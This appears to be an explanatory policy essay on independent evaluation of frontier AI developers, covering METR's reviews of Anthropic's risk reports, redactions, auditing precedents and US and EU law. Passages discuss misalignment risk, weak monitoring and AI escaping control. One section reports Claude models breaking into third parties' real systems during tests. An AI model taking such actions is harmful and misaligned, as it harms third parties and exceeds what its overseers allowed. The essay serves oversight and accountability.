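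Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund for evaluators. Leading developers would pay into it, and their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would get it started. Evaluators would then not depend on any one company for their income, though they might still depend on the industry's goodwill.

Free computing credits are a payment in kind. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost at least $17,000 at list prices, so an evaluator that relies on donated credits may have to stop testing when the donations end. Early access creates a similar dependence, because a developer can refuse it next time. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that independent auditors can typically use only a model's public interface and rarely see its training data or code.

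A developer's right to approve publication can bias the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose outside evaluators write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the developer blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, of which 86% are favourable, compared with 60% of the original ten.

Contracts with ordinary customers can have the same effect. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a database benchmark on which Oracle's software did badly. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Other database companies copied the restriction, which people still call a DeWitt clause.

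Staff also move between AI developers and the organizations that evaluate them. Former OpenAI employees founded Averi, an institute that works on standards for AI audits, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Some movement is hard to avoid, since few people learn how a leading developer works without working at one. But a reviewer may go easy on former colleagues or a possible future employer.

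### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times. These reviews concern danger rather than usefulness at work, but the same ties could affect either kind of review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The section argues from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and contains a review of the argument by Claude, the model under assessment. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

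In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

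METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

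In each of five reviews, METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that risk is low, but its access varied widely between reviews. Reporting only the agreement would be accurate but a poor summary, because it would leave out that variation.

| Review | What METR had | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
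| Sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report, including five passages withheld from the public, and answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed, but wanted more analysis in places |
| Automated research, May 2026 | The report and some non-public material | Agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report alone | Agreed as a best guess, but found the evidence far from adequate |
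| Automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic all five times, which could mean that Anthropic was right each time or that METR is lenient. The details of the reviews count against leniency. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and wrote that it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the last in the table, METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a point the company would have preferred to win. Still, outsiders can't rule out a milder bias in how METR weighs uncertain evidence.

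### More access and more redactions

Anthropic changed its terms for independent evaluators in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives METR's team access similar to an employee's and requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic gave up its veto but kept a right to redact certain kinds of information. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic decides what falls into the redactable categories.

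By then, METR had spent two months on a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

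Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a broader right than the one it had announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

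Readers can check much less than that. The published benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up its competitors. That reason is plausible, but the public still has to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

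Even so, the private material revealed a difference in wording that outsiders could not have found. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report put its research speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

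Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't do a bank examiner's job, although Anthropic makes that comparison. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges's further objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss an examiner because it dislikes the findings.

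### AEF-1 and the TPC's auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, has written a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence from the developer, access to the system, and transparency about the work, but doesn't prescribe the tests or the grading. Of these three areas, METR's October review was weakest on access, because METR saw only one document. On transparency, METR published the terms of the review, which let readers see how much power Anthropic had kept. AEF-1 is voluntary, so its conditions apply only if the developer accepts them.

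The database industry, which is older, went further in checking results. Computer companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988, after years of claims about database speed that could not be compared. One of its best-known benchmarks, TPC-C, simulates a wholesale supplier's orders, payments and deliveries. Before a company can publish a TPC-C result, a TPC-certified auditor must check the run. The rules allow the company to pay the auditor, but the auditor must not gain anything else from the outcome or have advised on performance for that test.

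| | TPC-C audit | METR's study at Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the evaluator | The TPC | Anthropic |
| Payment | A fee from the company tested | None, apart from free tokens |
| What the evaluator checks | Whether the run followed a detailed public specification | How far AI is speeding up research, with no agreed method |
| What the public sees | The full configuration, the price and the auditor's letter | METR's conclusions and the evidence that Anthropic did not redact |
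| Who can object | Other companies, through the TPC's formal process | Anyone, but without the redacted evidence |

The comparison suggests that payment matters less than Gyges's concerns about authority. The tested company pays a TPC auditor, but someone else certifies the auditor and writes the rules. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* describes a similar separation in ISAE 3000, an international standard for checks outside ordinary financial audits. The standard gives separate roles to the party responsible for what is being checked, the party that commissions the check and the practitioner who carries it out, although the first two may be the same company.

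The TPC also polices advertising. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for a newspaper advertisement that claimed to beat IBM on TPC-C before Oracle had published an audited result. The fine was trivial for Oracle, but IBM's salespeople could show customers the public ruling.

An auditor could do the same for the results table published at an agent's launch by confirming the model version, the harness, the budget and the number of runs, which are all matters of record. Certifying auditors wouldn't resolve whether a model is safe, which is a much less settled question.

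### Evidence for advertised performance

US consumer law already covers false claims about AI performance. The Federal Trade Commission's advertising policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, such as a test result, the company must have at least that proof.

The Commission applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate and said its developers had trained it on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the Commission's complaint, the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. Independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on ordinary text, little better than chance.

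The 45-point gap came from applying a result to a kind of text for which it didn't hold. The Commission's final order, from August 2025, forbids Workado from advertising how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report on its compliance, but the order sets no minimum accuracy. Workado paid no fine, though a breach of the order could lead to one.

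By the same reasoning, OpenAI could defend a statement that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a provider harness, because ARC Prize measured that score. The same evidence would not support an advertisement promising that Astra completes 99.9% of office work. Most launch tables fall between those cases, containing narrow, accurate claims that readers interpret more broadly. The Commission would have to show that the overall impression was likely to mislead customers.

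In October 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiries reportedly concern safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies rather than benchmark scores. The Commission has not accused either company of deceiving anyone.

### What companies tell investors

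Securities law allows a second group, investors, to object. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 after filing a registration statement, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in that document without proving that the company meant to deceive. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

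Another rule, 10b-5, covers claims made elsewhere, including in launch posts and interviews. Investors who sue under it must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The rule also applies to private companies' shares, but a listed company has far more shareholders and a daily share price that can fall when a claim is discredited.

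Leaving something out is usually legally safer for a company than telling half the truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the part of rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements. An empty cell in a table of rivals' scores would probably count as silence. Running two models in different harnesses and presenting the gap in their scores as a difference between the models looks more like a half-truth. A clear footnote about the harnesses would help the company's defence.

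In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-taking, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders.

### Safety rules in force

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

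Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should do their own testing and also bring in independent evaluators with expertise in the risk concerned and good information security. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. These provisions cover large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but not a misleading score for bookkeeping.

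California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also concerns catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and disclose how much they used third-party evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to hire any. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

### Proposals

No federal law in the United States requires outside evaluation of advanced AI models. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

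- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This comes closest to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, because a company couldn't send them away.

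Anthropic has also written a draft bill. Mowshowitz considers the leaked text not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. He also reports Nathan Calvin's objection that it seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Anthropic also planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Even if it is sincere, a developer that helps write the rules for its own evaluators has an obvious interest in the result.

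### The case against heavier checking

Thorough checking takes time. METR's study at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, or half a working year for one person, to examine one question about one company. OpenAI launched leading models in July, September and November 2026, so an eleven-week review of one model could easily end after its replacement had come out. If release had to wait for the review, customers would get each model months later. Large developers could cope with that delay more easily than small ones.

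Outside tests also create security risks. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and other attackers later probed its systems. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information but describes the incidents as near misses. Evaluators can also leak test content by publishing it. In a collection of posts from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its Canadian counterpart recommends explaining an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous data and material that could contaminate later tests.

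A badly built test can harm bystanders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into third parties' real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An outside check helped uncover the fourth case, which Anthropic found through transcripts it had missed until it was gathering material for METR.

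Developers know their own systems best, so the Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, for use "where appropriate". An evaluator who doesn't know which tools a model was trained with can easily underestimate it, as OpenAI argued about the neutral harness for ARC-AGI-3. But inside knowledge doesn't always make the evidence clear. Much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November study had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

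Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to auditing. An audit needs a clear claim and an agreed way to test it, and research on whether AI could escape human control has neither. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that many researchers can debate it, instead of relying on the private judgement of a few evaluators. Developers would have to give up some of the secrecy that Anthropic's redactions were meant to protect.

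These objections are much weaker for ordinary performance claims. A developer that advertises an agent's score has already run the test and has the settings and logs. An auditor checking those records doesn't need to see trade secrets about how the model was trained, and the work could take days rather than months.
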